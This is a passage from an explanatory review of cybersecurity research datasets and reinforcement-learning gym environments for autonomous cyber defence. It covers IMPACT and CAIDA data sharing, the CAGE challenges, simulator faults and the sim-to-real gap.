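Some firms let researchers see their data by hiring doctoral students as interns or, like Symantec, inviting vetted outsiders to work on their premises. Moore and colleagues note that the data an intern uses usually stays with the company, and that programmes for outsiders have struggled to meet demand and are often short-lived.

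*Cybersecurity Research Datasets* (2018), a University of Tulsa study by Zheng, Robbins and colleagues, showed how seldom academics share their data. It draws on 965 of the 2,037 papers presented at ten conferences and workshops between 2012 and 2016. About a fifth of the datasets that researchers created were public, compared with about three quarters of the existing datasets they used. The rate of sharing did not improve over the period.

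In the same study, papers that created a dataset and published it received 14.2 citations a year, compared with 9.3 for papers that kept theirs private and 10 for papers that created no data. The advantage of publishing the dataset remained in regressions that controlled for the paper's age, where it appeared and the type of data.

This correlation can't prove that sharing causes citations. A well-funded group may write more influential papers and also have staff to prepare data for release. Authors who are confident in their work may be more willing to let others examine it. A fashionable topic may involve data that is easy to publish. The regressions don't measure these factors. Reverse causation is less likely, because a dataset counted as public only if the paper itself said so, and authors had to decide that before anyone could cite the paper. A stronger test would be to offer randomly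 chosen authors help with releasing their data, then compare their citations with everyone else's. Even if sharing does bring citations, citations reward academics and are worth little to a firm.

Nor does citing a paper mean using its data. At the University of Florida, Crowder, Lu and colleagues, in *Data to Infinity and Beyond*, traced what happened to datasets from seven conferences on security, internet measurement and related subjects:

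| Papers published from 2019 to 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| All papers | 3,840 |
| Created a dataset as a main contribution | 948 |
| Stated that the data was public | 287 |
| Had data that the researchers could actually open | 265 |
| Also had at least 20 citations | 92 |
| Had data that a later paper reused | About 54 |

Of the 92 well-cited datasets, 41% had never been reused, and the rest had a median of two reuses. One paper on privacy consent notices had more than 400 citations, but nobody had reused its data. Poor documentation is part of the problem. Two researchers tried to understand each of the 265 datasets and could not do so for 16% of them, even with the original paper.

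The results for internet traffic seem especially damaging to the case for sharing data. Nine of the 92 datasets contained such traffic, and none had been reused more than once. Several later studies cited these datasets but collected new data. Crowder and colleagues suggest that researchers want current traffic and can easily collect it with free scanning tools. Company records are different because outsiders can't collect them. The study's only dataset of mobile phone traffic may be a closer comparison. Such traffic is hard to collect, and other researchers reused the dataset 42 times.

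The study also measured only reuse in new research, so someone who downloaded a dataset just to check the published results would not appear in its figures. Low reuse is therefore weak evidence against publishing data for verification, though it is much stronger evidence against expecting every published dataset to lead to new discoveries.

### What IMPACT's data was worth

By September 2018, 14 organisations had offered 209 datasets through IMPACT and received 2,276 requests, 58% of them for data about attacks. Moore and colleagues estimated that this sharing had created $663 million in value. They multiplied the number of requests by the median annual cost of supplying data ($291,575 among eight suppliers), reasoning that each researcher who received data avoided the cost of collecting it.

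The department's own survey suggests that most researchers avoided no such cost. Among the 114 responses, 60.4% said they had used the data they requested. Of those users, 72% said they would not otherwise have collected it. Counting savings only for the other 28% gives

$$2{,}276 \times 0.604 \times 0.28 \times \$291{,}575 \approx \$112 \text{ million}.$$

This leaves out the unmeasured value of research that would not have happened without the data. It may still overstate the savings, because a supplier's annual cost can cover many datasets when a researcher needs only one. People who used the data may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The people who wrote the study had an interest in the result, because the department paid for the research and IMPACT (2017) named one of them, Erin Kenneally, as its program manager.

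The case for paying holds even if the figure is lower than $663 million. The four leading suppliers spent between $1,567 and $13,394 per request, and the survey implies that 17% of requests save someone from collecting data. At that rate, even the most expensive supplier covers its costs if collection would have cost those researchers an average of $79,000, which seems plausible for data about attacks. Less popular datasets would be harder to justify, because Moore and colleagues found almost no relationship between what data cost to supply and how many people wanted it.

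### Overfitting and ageing

A public benchmark encourages overfitting, which means tuning a detector to the peculiarities of a test instead of making it better at detecting attacks. Even without such tuning, the best published score will be partly luck. Suppose 100 teams each enter a detector with an 80% chance of catching any given attack, and the test contains 32 web attacks, as the cleaned version of CICIDS2017 does. If the results are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one team will catch 31 or more (about 97%). With 10,000 attacks in the test, the luckiest team would typically score only about 81%.

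Larger tests therefore make it less likely that a detector scores well by luck, but they do not stop it from exploiting peculiarities such as the time-to-live values in the DARPA data. The organiser can also keep the test data secret, run each team's detector on it and limit the number of attempts. Private data does not prevent overfitting, because a team can adjust its detector to its own secret test just as easily, and outsiders cannot tell that it has done so.

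Shared data also becomes outdated. In the IMPACT figures, each additional year of age was associated with 0.6 to 0.9 fewer requests per dataset, while datasets that were still growing received about 6.6 more requests than those that had stopped. The most reused dataset in Crowder and colleagues' study was Tranco, a list of the million most popular internet domains that its creators update regularly. Other researchers had reused it 499 times. Regular updates can't fully explain this reuse, since a list of domains is also far simpler to use than a traffic recording.

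Old recordings remain useful for comparing detectors on equal terms and for studying how attacks change. But a programme that funds a single recording should expect interest in it to fade. Research funding favours such one-off projects because grants are short, and claffy and colleagues add that conferences prefer new findings to repeated measurements.

### IMPACT's end and its successors

IMPACT also had funding problems. In October 2018, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list (Bill, 2018) quoted an announcement that the programme would close that December for lack of funding. It survived longer, since CAIDA was still sending researchers to the IMPACT website for some of its data in October 2020. ANT, a University of Southern California group that had supplied data through IMPACT, now offers its datasets through a newer portal called COMUNDA.

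*Community Datasets* (Mirkovic, Heidemann and colleagues, 2026) describes COMUNDA, a portal funded by the US National Science Foundation, as similar to IMPACT "but lower friction". Data stays with its owner, and the portal handles requests and agreements. Users can submit corrected labels, which might have exposed the errors in CICIDS2017 sooner. After about a year, the portal had around 100 users.

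A related project supplies labeled data from two networks that serve universities and other public institutions, one based in Miami and the other in Denver. It combines flow records with alerts from two commercial intrusion detectors. The alerts often give the wrong times for an attack, so the team wrote a program that searches the surrounding traffic for the attack's real start and end.

Like the University of Virginia's logs, this data doesn't show lateral movement inside an institution. Some of the Denver routers also record only one packet in 4,096. Even if the 45,000 packets of the invented intrusion had crossed one of them, that router would have recorded about 11.

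CAIDA has lasted longer than IMPACT. Its best-known instrument is a network telescope, a large block of mostly unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so the traffic they receive is unsolicited, such as scans from infected machines. CAIDA also records an hour of traffic each month on a major internet link and shares the anonymised packet headers. In its annual report for 2025, CAIDA (2026) describes a new project to produce labeled telescope data for testing AI systems. CAIDA is also replacing fully open downloads with a simple registration system, partly to show funders who uses the data.

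CAIDA has survived on what it calls "an intermittent series of short-term research grants". The next phase of its measurement infrastructure was still awaiting a decision in June 2026. Its data is excellent for studying the internet as a whole, but it doesn't show what happens inside a company.

European programmes have also depended on funders. Moore and colleagues mention two that collected security data for other researchers, the EU-supported WOMBAT project and the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre in Britain. They argue that anyone who gives such data away needs a benefactor, usually a government. In Germany, fkie-cad's *Related work* catalogues existing intrusion datasets, a cheaper approach that helps researchers find data but doesn't produce any.

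### Paying for data or requiring it

The US government has ordered its agencies to open up their data. President Biden signed the order *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* on 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* explains that President Trump's order of June 2025 left Biden's order in force but edited it line by line.

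The June text, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), required the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation to ensure by 1 November 2025 that "existing datasets for cyber defense research" were accessible to academics, "either securely or publicly". The duty applied only as far as was feasible, and agencies could take business confidentiality and national security into account. An agency that judged most of its data too sensitive could therefore comply while releasing very little. The clause also covers only existing datasets and places no duty on private firms.

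Two of the four bodies, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation, were in very different positions when the order appeared. In April 2025 the department had halted all grants from its Science and Technology Directorate, the former sponsor of IMPACT, according to Washington Technology's *DHS cancels S&T grants under a new mission focus for the directorate* (2025). The June order still made that directorate responsible for the department's share of the work. The National Science Foundation funds both COMUNDA and CAIDA's labeled data, though this doesn't show that either project was a response to the order.

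Private firms would need stronger incentives to share data. Participants in a 2023 workshop suggested tax credits for sharing and safeguards against damage to a firm's reputation (Kallitsis, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2023, *Report for NSF Workshop on Community Research Infrastructure*). claffy and colleagues want the government to limit the liability of firms that share data responsibly for documented research, and to make clear that sharing is a normal part of running critical infrastructure.

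Some evidence suggests that researchers share more data when journals require it. The psychology journal *Cognition* began to require open data in 2015, and Crowder and colleagues cite a study that found a 53% increase in statements about data availability and a 40% increase in reusable datasets. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading conference, has required authors to publish their data and code or justify withholding them. However, the committees that check such material at security conferences don't assess the quality of the data.

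A conference can impose these rules because authors want their papers accepted. Companies have no such incentive, and a law that forced them to release records could not easily make them label and explain the data well. Mandatory release is therefore better suited to publicly funded data, while getting records from companies probably requires payment as well as legal protection.

Firms could also pay collectively. Moore and colleagues cite fees of $10,000 to $100,000 to join industry groups where firms exchange threat information. Most of these groups share only among their members, but a few organisations, including the Anti-Phishing Working Group and Spamhaus, already give vetted researchers access to their lists of malicious addresses. Sharing labeled traffic this way would cost more because the records would have to be prepared and disguised.

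## How a gym environment lets an agent act and be scored

A recording can't show what would have happened if the defenders had acted differently, and even a long log of past decisions contains little evidence about a policy nobody followed.

Suppose a firm logs 1,000 alerts, what its analysts did about each one, and what happened next. The analysts isolated the machine in 20 cases. A researcher wants to know how the firm would have fared if it had always isolated the machine. Only those 20 cases show what happens after isolation. If isolation stopped the attack in 15 of them, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

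Most intrusions require several decisions. If the analysts chose isolation with probability 0.02 at each alert, independently of their other choices, the chance of three isolations in a row would be 0.02³, or eight in a million. The firm would have to log 125,000 sequences of three alerts to expect one such run. If the analysts independently chose the policy's action with probability $q$ at each decision, about $Nq^k$ of $N$ sequences of $k$ decisions would match the policy.

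Analysts' real choices aren't independent, so the log might contain a few more examples than this. But analysts tend to isolate the machines that worry them most, and results from the worst attacks may not apply to ordinary alerts. A log is more useful for judging a policy close to what the analysts already do. For example, a policy of never isolating anything would match 94% of the three-decision sequences. To evaluate a very different policy, researchers need an environment in which an agent can try it.

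### Simulators, emulators and cyber ranges

Standen and colleagues designed CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, to run the same scenario in either a rule-based simulator or an emulator that runs real software, so they defined every action twice. In the simulator, an action has preconditions and effects. For example, an attacker can break into a Windows server only if the attacker can reach it and it runs a vulnerable service. The effect is a new attacker session in the simulator's description of that server. In the emulator, the same action is a command that launches Metasploit, a standard attack toolkit, against a Windows virtual machine.

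Simulators are much faster than emulators. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) timed CybORG's simulator at 3.15 milliseconds a step in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a report from research centres at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute. At that speed, a million steps take less than an hour, whereas an emulator would need 116 days if each real command took ten seconds. Researchers therefore usually train agents in a simulator and use an emulator, if at all, to check them afterwards. Some agents that succeed in the simulator fail in the emulator.

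A cyber range is an isolated network, usually emulated, for attack and defence exercises or tests. According to *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025), DARPA developed the first ones in the United States. Larger versions include an imitation internet, generated users and traffic, and simulated attacks. Some also use physical equipment. For example, exercises at the Muscatatuck Urban Training Complex in the United States can involve the site's own infrastructure.

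The definitions are harder to apply to a range that runs real software for a fictional company. In the network that Hürten and colleagues built, the web server and browsers were real programs, and only the five employees were simulated, using scripts. This range is an emulator because the attacker has to defeat real software.

A test on a cyber range is better evidence about software than about how employees would react, because the employees are scripted. An exploit that works on the range's web server should also work on the same version elsewhere with the same settings. But if a defender disconnects a workstation and no employee complains, this may only mean that the scripts don't include complaints.

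A range can also be a gym environment if its builders add the right interface. Canada's defence research agency did this with CyGIL, in which agents learn on an emulated network.

### The gym interface

A gym environment has a standard set of commands, so any learning program can connect to it. OpenAI popularised the format. Lohn and colleagues explain that this standard format lets people who know networks build the environment while people who know machine learning train the agent. In cart-pole, a simple example, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it.

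The main loop is short:

```
observation = env.reset()
total = 0
finished = False
while not finished:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, finished = env.step(action)
    total = total + reward
```

The `reset` command restores the network to its starting state and gives the agent its first observation. The `step` command carries out the actions of the agent, the attacker, and any users. It then gives the agent a new observation, a reward, and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended. The total reward over an episode is called the return.

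CybORG's raw observation is a structured description of what the agent can see of each machine, including its users, processes and network connections. It also shows whether the agent's last action succeeded, failed or had an unknown result. A neural network needs a fixed-length row of numbers, so a program called a wrapper converts the description into one.

In this example, the network has the workstation and file server from the invented intrusion, plus a backup server. In each step, the defender either waits or restores one machine, and then the attacker acts. The simulator then calculates the reward: −2 for each compromised machine, −1 if the defender restored a machine, and +0.1 if it waited. The attacker's script breaks into the workstation in step 1, and the detector misses this break-in. As long as the script controls a machine, it then scans another in one step and breaks into it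 in the next.

| Step | Defender | Attacker | Compromised machines | New observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits | Breaks into workstation | Workstation | Nothing unusual | 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 |
| 2 | Waits | Scans file server | Workstation | Scan of file server from workstation | 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 |
| 3 | Restores file server | Breaks into file server | Workstation, file server | Alarm on file server | −1 − 4 = −5 |
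| 4 | Restores file server | Scans file server | Workstation | Scan of file server from workstation | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| 5 | Restores workstation | Has no machine to act from | None | Nothing unusual; episode ends | −1 |

The return is −12.8. The defender mistakenly restored the machine that the attacker had scanned instead of the one the scan came from. A researcher can restart the simulator from the same state to find out what other choices would have led to, which a recording of the original episode would not show. Restoring the workstation in step 3 and then waiting gives −4.6, and waiting throughout gives −17.5.

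The agent never sees the column of compromised machines, but the reward of −1.9 in step 1 reveals the break-in that the detector missed. This leak does no harm if the training program uses rewards only to adjust the policy. An agent that received the reward as part of its observation would learn to rely on information that no real network provides.

### The main environments

Environments differ in what they model, which side they train and how closely they resemble real networks:

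| Environment | Builder | What it models | Side it trains | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASim | Jonathon Schwartz, as a student | Breaking into a network machine by machine | Attack | Simple simulator; the later NASimEmu adds an emulator |
| CyberBattleSim | Microsoft | Lateral movement in a Windows company network | Attack, against a fixed defender | Abstract simulator |
| CybORG | Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group | Machines with files, processes, users and connections | Both, though the CAGE challenges train defenders | Fairly detailed simulator, with an emulator in the original design |
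| FARLAND | MITRE and the US National Security Agency | Network traffic, including deceptive attackers | Both | Simulator and emulator, not public |
| Yawning Titan | Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | A graph of connected machines that an attacker may infect | Mainly defence | Very abstract simulator |
| PrimAITE | QinetiQ, for a Dstl programme | Machines, links, firewall rules, traffic and users | Defence | More detailed simulator |
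| Cyberwheel | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Networks with detectors and decoys | Mainly defence | Simulator with adjustable detail |

Offensive environments came first. Lohn and colleagues observe that in 2020, NASim, an undergraduate's thesis project, was still among the most advanced tools online for applying reinforcement learning to cyber security. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim followed in 2021. Apple adapted it for defence but kept its version private.

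Yawning Titan and PrimAITE differ widely in fidelity. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) calls Yawning Titan "reception-level", after the first year of English primary school. Yawning Titan's attacker moves through a graph of the network, and its attacks succeed or fail by chance. The review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) adds that neither the attacker's nor the defender's actions match realistic ones.

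PrimAITE, the "Primary-level AI Training Environment", also models ordinary users' traffic. *Using Quantum Solved Deep Boltzmann Machines to Increase the Data Efficiency* (2024) explains that PrimAITE's red agents can change the state of machines or block this traffic. A defender can therefore lose points because users can't work, even if the attacker has not taken over any machine.

Simple simulators are still useful because they run quickly, and researchers can use them to compare learning algorithms before spending time on a more realistic network. Adding detail also takes time. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) estimates that building an environment from scratch can take a year or more, even if the result is not realistic enough to produce agents for a real network. It calls for a standard set of environments that vary both the network and the attacker's strategy.

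### CAGE 1 and 2

TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs the CAGE challenges as public competitions. The first ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and the second from April to July 2022. In both, a single agent defends a small company network.

The Mindrake team won the first challenge. Its paper, *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports average returns of −8.09 and −4.58 against the two active attackers in 100-step episodes. The agent lost 10 points for each step the operational server was compromised, and the paper concludes that on average the server was never compromised. The average doesn't rule out occasional failures, because an attacker that held the server for five steps in one episode out of ten would lower it by only 5 points.

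CAGE 2 has many more actions. Its organisers describe the task in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023). The network has five user machines, three enterprise servers, a machine for the defender, three operational machines, and the operational server that a factory depends on. The attacker always keeps full control of the user machine where it starts, because the defender can't remove it from there.

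The defender's two network-wide actions are doing nothing and monitoring. The eleven for each machine are as follows:

- *Analyse* looks for signs of a break-in.
- *Remove* expels an attacker who doesn't yet have administrator rights.
- *Restore* resets the machine whatever rights the attacker has, but costs a point.
- Eight decoy actions each set up a different fake service for the attacker to waste time on.

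Lohn and colleagues count 158 actions in total instead of 145, which is one more for each machine.

The observation consists of 52 ones and zeros, four for each machine. For example, according to the documentation for a corrected version, the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, 1000 means that the defender has detected a scan, and 1011 means that it detected a break-in on the previous turn. The defender detects every scan but usually only 95% of break-ins.

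Both sides choose their actions before seeing what the other will do, so the simulator needs rules for conflicts. If the attacker is gaining administrator rights while the defender uses *Remove* on the same machine, the attacker succeeds. If the defender uses *Restore* instead, the defender succeeds. If the defender sets up a decoy during a break-in, it is too late to stop that break-in.

The reward at each step is

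$$R = -0.1(h-1) - s - r - 10i,$$

where $h$ is the number of user and operational machines under the attacker's full control, $s$ is the number of such servers, $r$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and $i$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from $h$ because the defender can't recover the attacker's starting machine. If the attacker controls that machine, one other user machine and three servers, and disrupts the operational server, the reward is −0.1 − 3 − 10 = −13.1.

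The organisers tested each defender against B-line, which knows the layout and takes the direct route, Meander, which sweeps each subnet, and Sleep, which does nothing. Each test consisted of 1,000 episodes of 30, 50 or 100 steps. Nearly all the defenders scored a perfect 0 against Sleep, which shows that they had learned not to restore machines needlessly. Kiely and colleagues report these 95% confidence intervals for a selection of entries in 100-step episodes:

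| Entry | Method | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Hierarchy, with some hand-written rules | −14.0 to −13.5 | −16.8 to −16.4 |
| Agent 2 | Policies that vote | −11.8 to −11.0 | −19.7 to −19.1 |
| Agent 10 | Single policy | −17.8 to −16.6 | −23.5 to −22.4 |
| Agent 14 | Hierarchy | −17.8 to −17.1 | −59.3 to −56.2 |
| Agent 16 | Single policy, with extra exploration | −56.9 to −51.1 | −30.6 to −26.8 |

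Agent 1 had the best total score across all the tests, so it must be the winning entry, from Cardiff University. In 100 steps against B-line, it lost about as much as a defender loses in one step of the disruption calculated above.

In a hierarchy, a selector identifies the attacker and hands control to a policy trained against it. According to Lohn and colleagues, the winner had one set of networks for each of the two active attackers and considered only 36 of the possible actions. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) describes its method as PPO with greedy decoys. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common learning algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. "Greedy" means a simple rule picks the best available decoy, so the network doesn't have to learn which of the eight to use.

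The winner placed more decoys in short episodes. In longer ones, it relied increasingly on finding and removing the attacker before it gained administrator rights. Agent 2 used many more decoys and did better against B-line but worse against Meander. A decoy takes one step to set up, while the attacker usually needs at least two to realise it is fake.

Kiely and colleagues conclude that hierarchies were the most capable class of agent. However, Agent 14, also a hierarchy, did very badly against Meander. The design also suits a competition with two active attackers, both known in advance, because the selector only has to tell them apart. Against an unfamiliar attacker, the selector would still choose a defender trained against one of those two.

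The contest also did not show that learning beats hand-written rules, because only one entry used no neural network. That entry searched ahead through possible moves and was so slow that the organisers could run only two episodes of each test.

### Faults in CAGE 2

An agent can learn only from what the environment returns, so errors in the software become part of the task. The organisers fixed two errors in August 2022, after the deadline. One exploit had always failed on two of the user machines, and the first observation had wrongly shown that an attacker had scanned every machine. The Cardiff team had trained its agent on the faulty version, so *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* retrained it to get a fair baseline.

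Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found and corrected more errors, of three main kinds:

- Some actions didn't work properly. The simulator confused one decoy with another, and certain exploits failed on machines they should have worked on.
- Only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine.
- The defender's observation sometimes failed to show a break-in, which made attacks on certain machines much harder to detect.

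The *Remove* action also reported success every time, even when the attacker was still on the machine. An agent trained on the original version could therefore learn habits that were useful only because of these errors. The competition's ranking is still valid for the version everyone used, but scores from the original and corrected versions are not comparable.

Emerson and colleagues also wrote MiniCAGE, a simplified version of CAGE 2 that runs up to about 1,000 times as fast when it simulates many networks at once. To check that it behaves the same way, they ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders in both versions, for 500 episodes each. The average returns matched closely. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses MiniCAGE for its experiments.

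The time saved in training also depends on the agent. According to Lohn and colleagues' measurements of the CAGE 2 winner, the original simulator takes 63 seconds to run 20,000 steps, while the agent takes 19 seconds to choose its actions and a fraction of a second to update its policy. Making the simulator alone 950 times faster would reduce the total from about 83 seconds to about 20. To reduce it much further, the agent would have to choose actions for many simulated networks at once, which graphics processors do well.

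### CAGE 3 and 4

The later challenges involve teams of defenders. In CAGE 3, which ran from September 2022 to February 2023, the teams protected a network of drones. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues present CAGE 4 as a test of whether teams of learning agents can protect larger company networks that would be too much for a single agent.

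*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the CAGE 4 network, which has a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. Simulated users work throughout, with a small chance that one falls for a phishing message and gives the attacker access to another machine. An episode has a planning phase and then two missions. During each mission, the network cuts off certain operational zones, so the defenders have to work with different connections.

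The network's layout changes at random between episodes. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that this was the main obstacle for the other teams of learning agents. Its own entry, KEEP, represents the network as a graph and applies the same learned rules to any machine or connection, so it doesn't need a fixed number of machines. KEEP finished fifth of 14 with a score of −193.68, compared with the leader's −113.81, and was the highest-placed entry that didn't rely on hand-written rules.

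Actions in CAGE 4 take time, unlike in CAGE 2. Restoring a machine takes five steps, for example, and an agent is supposed to wait until the restore finishes before acting again. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that if the agent doesn't wait, the simulator discards the new action without reporting an error. If the discarded action was a *Restore*, the team still loses a point. The observation described in the challenge's documentation doesn't show whether an agent is busy, so an agent that relies on it must count the steps itself.

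Rice and colleagues measured the effect on two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, whose own wrappers check whether an agent is busy. Turning off this check lowered KEEP's score by about 100 points per episode. It lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 146 points, which more than doubled its loss. H-MARL's agents still carried out exactly the same actions, so the drop in its score came entirely from penalties for actions that never happened.

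The official evaluation script also fixes the network's random choices but not the policy's. Rice and colleagues estimate that this gives KEEP's average over 100 episodes a standard error of about 6.3 points. The gap between first and second place in the competition was smaller, at 4.65 points.

### Training attackers

The attackers in the CAGE challenges follow scripts, which makes tests easy to repeat but lets defenders prepare for a predictable opponent. Rice and colleagues gave the CAGE 4 attacker a new script with the same set of actions. The new attacker spends less time exploring, escalates its privileges more readily and keeps returning to machines it already controls. Against it, the average score of the defender KEEP fell from −187 to −1,116, and that of another defender, H-MARL, fell from −136 to −843.

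An attacker that learns could discover such strategies for itself. Standen and colleagues trained one with eight types of action, including scanning for machines, guessing passwords and routing traffic through a machine it had already taken over. For each action it also had to choose details, such as the target's address. A filter limited its choices to addresses and passwords it had already encountered, because otherwise it could have memorized the right answers over many episodes.

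Attackers also need a memory, because a password found on one machine may unlock another machine several steps later, and a policy that considers only the latest observation does not retain it. Standen and colleagues used a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next. CyGIL keeps discovered files and passwords in a separate database, and the agent observes only whether it has found any. According to Lohn and colleagues, agents in CyberBattleSim had no way to remember a password for the next step.

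MiniCAGE also lets researchers train attackers on the CAGE 2 network. It is still uncertain whether good defenders require good attackers, and Lohn and colleagues warn that someone could steal or leak an offensive agent. The danger depends partly on the environment the agent was trained in. An agent trained in Yawning Titan has learned when to attack a point on a graph but contains no working exploit. An agent that controls Metasploit can break into real machines, although that toolkit is already public.

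### The 2023 report and what followed

Lohn and colleagues, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), interviewed 23 experts, reviewed the literature and examined CybORG's code. Their report describes autonomous cyber defence as being at an early stage. They found no system in operational use and called the existing demonstrations more academic than practical.

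Lohn and colleagues used the size of the CAGE 2 winner to show how simple the task still was. Its neural networks had 20,938 parameters in total. A typical agent for cart-pole has 450, while AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had 8.2 million. Lohn and colleagues acknowledge that size is a rough guide to difficulty, but the environments also included only a small fraction of the kinds of action available to real attackers and defenders.

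The report recommended larger and more realistic environments, shared facilities for training and testing, long-term funding, more competitions and more data sharing. It also recommended that governments decide how much an agent could do without human approval.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* reports that the defence research agencies of Britain, the United States and Canada formally agreed in 2024 to work together on AI for cyber security. CAGE 4 provided a larger and more varied network, and Hürten and colleagues published another defence gym in 2026. There has been less progress on data, since the US order to open up datasets covers only those that government agencies already hold.

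Operational use has hardly changed. Many firms let software isolate or reset machines automatically, but the software follows rules people wrote. As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

The report focused on reinforcement learning, but researchers have since also tried large language models as defenders, including in CAGE 4. Only one team qualified in the AICA Challenge, another competition for defence agents, according to its *Results* page. To qualify, entries had to finish at least three scenarios, score about as well as a hand-written agent and use machine learning to make decisions. The team, from Argentina's Universidad Nacional de Cuyo, used a language model to choose actions but kept the hand-written agent's code for exploring the network.

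## Whether results carry over to real networks

Researchers know of no learned defender in everyday use on a company network, so they have no results from one to compare with simulator scores. Instead, they train an agent in one test environment and then run it in a more realistic one. If $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy $\pi$ in its training environment and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ is its average return on a real network, the sim-to-real gap is

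$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

A small gap doesn't make an agent good, because an agent that does equally badly in both places has no gap at all.

### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. Their paper came out of a November 2025 workshop where 25 people from universities, companies and governments pooled their experience of building environments for cyber defence. The paper records expert judgement and contains no measurements of the gap.

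The virtualisation gap is the difference between the imitation network and the real one, including their machines, users and attackers. Training an agent on a working network under real attack would remove this gap but not the modelling gap, which arises when a designer turns a network into a decision problem by dividing time into steps and choosing the observations, actions and rewards.

The table gives an example of each part. The example about users comes from *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), and the example about actions comes from *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023).

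| Gap | Part | Simplification in a simulator | On a real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation | Network and machines | An exploit works on every machine that runs the vulnerable service | It can also fail because of a machine's settings or a slow connection |
| Virtualisation | Users | Users never do anything suspicious | An administrator's health check can look exactly like an attacker's port scan |
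| Virtualisation | Attackers | The attacker follows one fixed plan | Attackers adapt, and some wait for months |
| Modelling | Timing | Attacker and defender take turns | Everyone acts at once, and actions take from seconds to minutes |
| Modelling | Observations | The defender sees which machines the attacker controls | The defender sees logs and alerts, which can be late or wrong |
| Modelling | Actions | "Lateral movement" is a single action | Attackers have many ways to move, each of which needs different conditions |
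| Modelling | Rewards | Losing a laptop costs as much as losing a server | The business would miss the server far more |

Participants in the workshop complained about "magic" observations, which come straight from the simulator's internal state, such as a list of compromised machines. An agent that relies on such a list can't work on a real network, where nobody can supply it. Designers also make the opposite mistake and give the agent less information than a human analyst would have, such as a single bit for each machine.

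Turn-based simulators don't show how much can happen between two decisions. In the invented intrusion, the attacker starts copying 48 megabytes of documents at 02:14:07 and finishes 41 seconds later. A turn-based simulator might treat the whole copy as one action, which the defender either prevents or doesn't. Suppose a real defender checks for alerts every 30 seconds, including at 02:14:30. If the copy runs at a steady speed, the attacker has already taken 27 megabytes by then. If isolating the workstation takes another ten seconds, the total reaches 39 megabytes. Hicks and colleagues consider timing an unsolved problem. They mention one environment, R3ACE, that models continuous time, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

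### Moving attackers between test environments

An agent's performance can drop sharply even between two simulators. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained an attacker in Cyberwheel and ran it in another simulator, NetSecGame, without further training. They wrote a translation layer to convert the agent's choices into the nearest equivalent actions. The attacker won 99.1% of episodes in Cyberwheel but 47.4% in NetSecGame. An attacker choosing actions at random won 0.2% of episodes in NetSecGame, so a good deal of the trained agent's skill carried over.

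Saika and colleagues then added a neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike. This reduced the gap between the attacker's win rates in the two simulators from about 52 percentage points to 15, but only because its win rate in Cyberwheel fell to 60.5%. Its win rate in NetSecGame also fell slightly, to 45.2%. The method worked better in a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, where the attacker won all 20 test episodes with the extra network and none without it.

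Moving from a simulator to real software is harder. Du and Kiekintveld cite a 66% success rate when agents trained in CybORG's simulator moved to its emulator.

Li and colleagues, who built CyGIL for Canada's defence research agency, had more success by generating the simulator from recordings of the emulator. The emulator ran real attack tools on a network of nine machines in four subnets. The attacker started on a machine already compromised through phishing and had to take over the server that controls the Windows accounts. The attacker could choose from several hundred variants of 16 techniques. Training in the emulator took nine days with one learning algorithm and twelve with another.

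The team logged 157,000 steps in the emulator and counted the results of each action. If $C(o,a,o')$ is the number of times that action $a$ after observation $o$ led to observation $o'$, the simulator uses the probability

$$P(o' \mid o,a) = \frac{C(o,a,o')}{\sum_{o''} C(o,a,o'')}.$$

The simulator takes its probabilities from logged attempts, so nobody has to write rules for how the network behaves. If a password guess worked in 30 of 200 logged attempts from the same situation, it works 15% of the time in the simulator. Training took between 6 and 26 minutes on a laptop. When tested in the emulator, all the trained agents carried out the best attack in more than 50 episodes.

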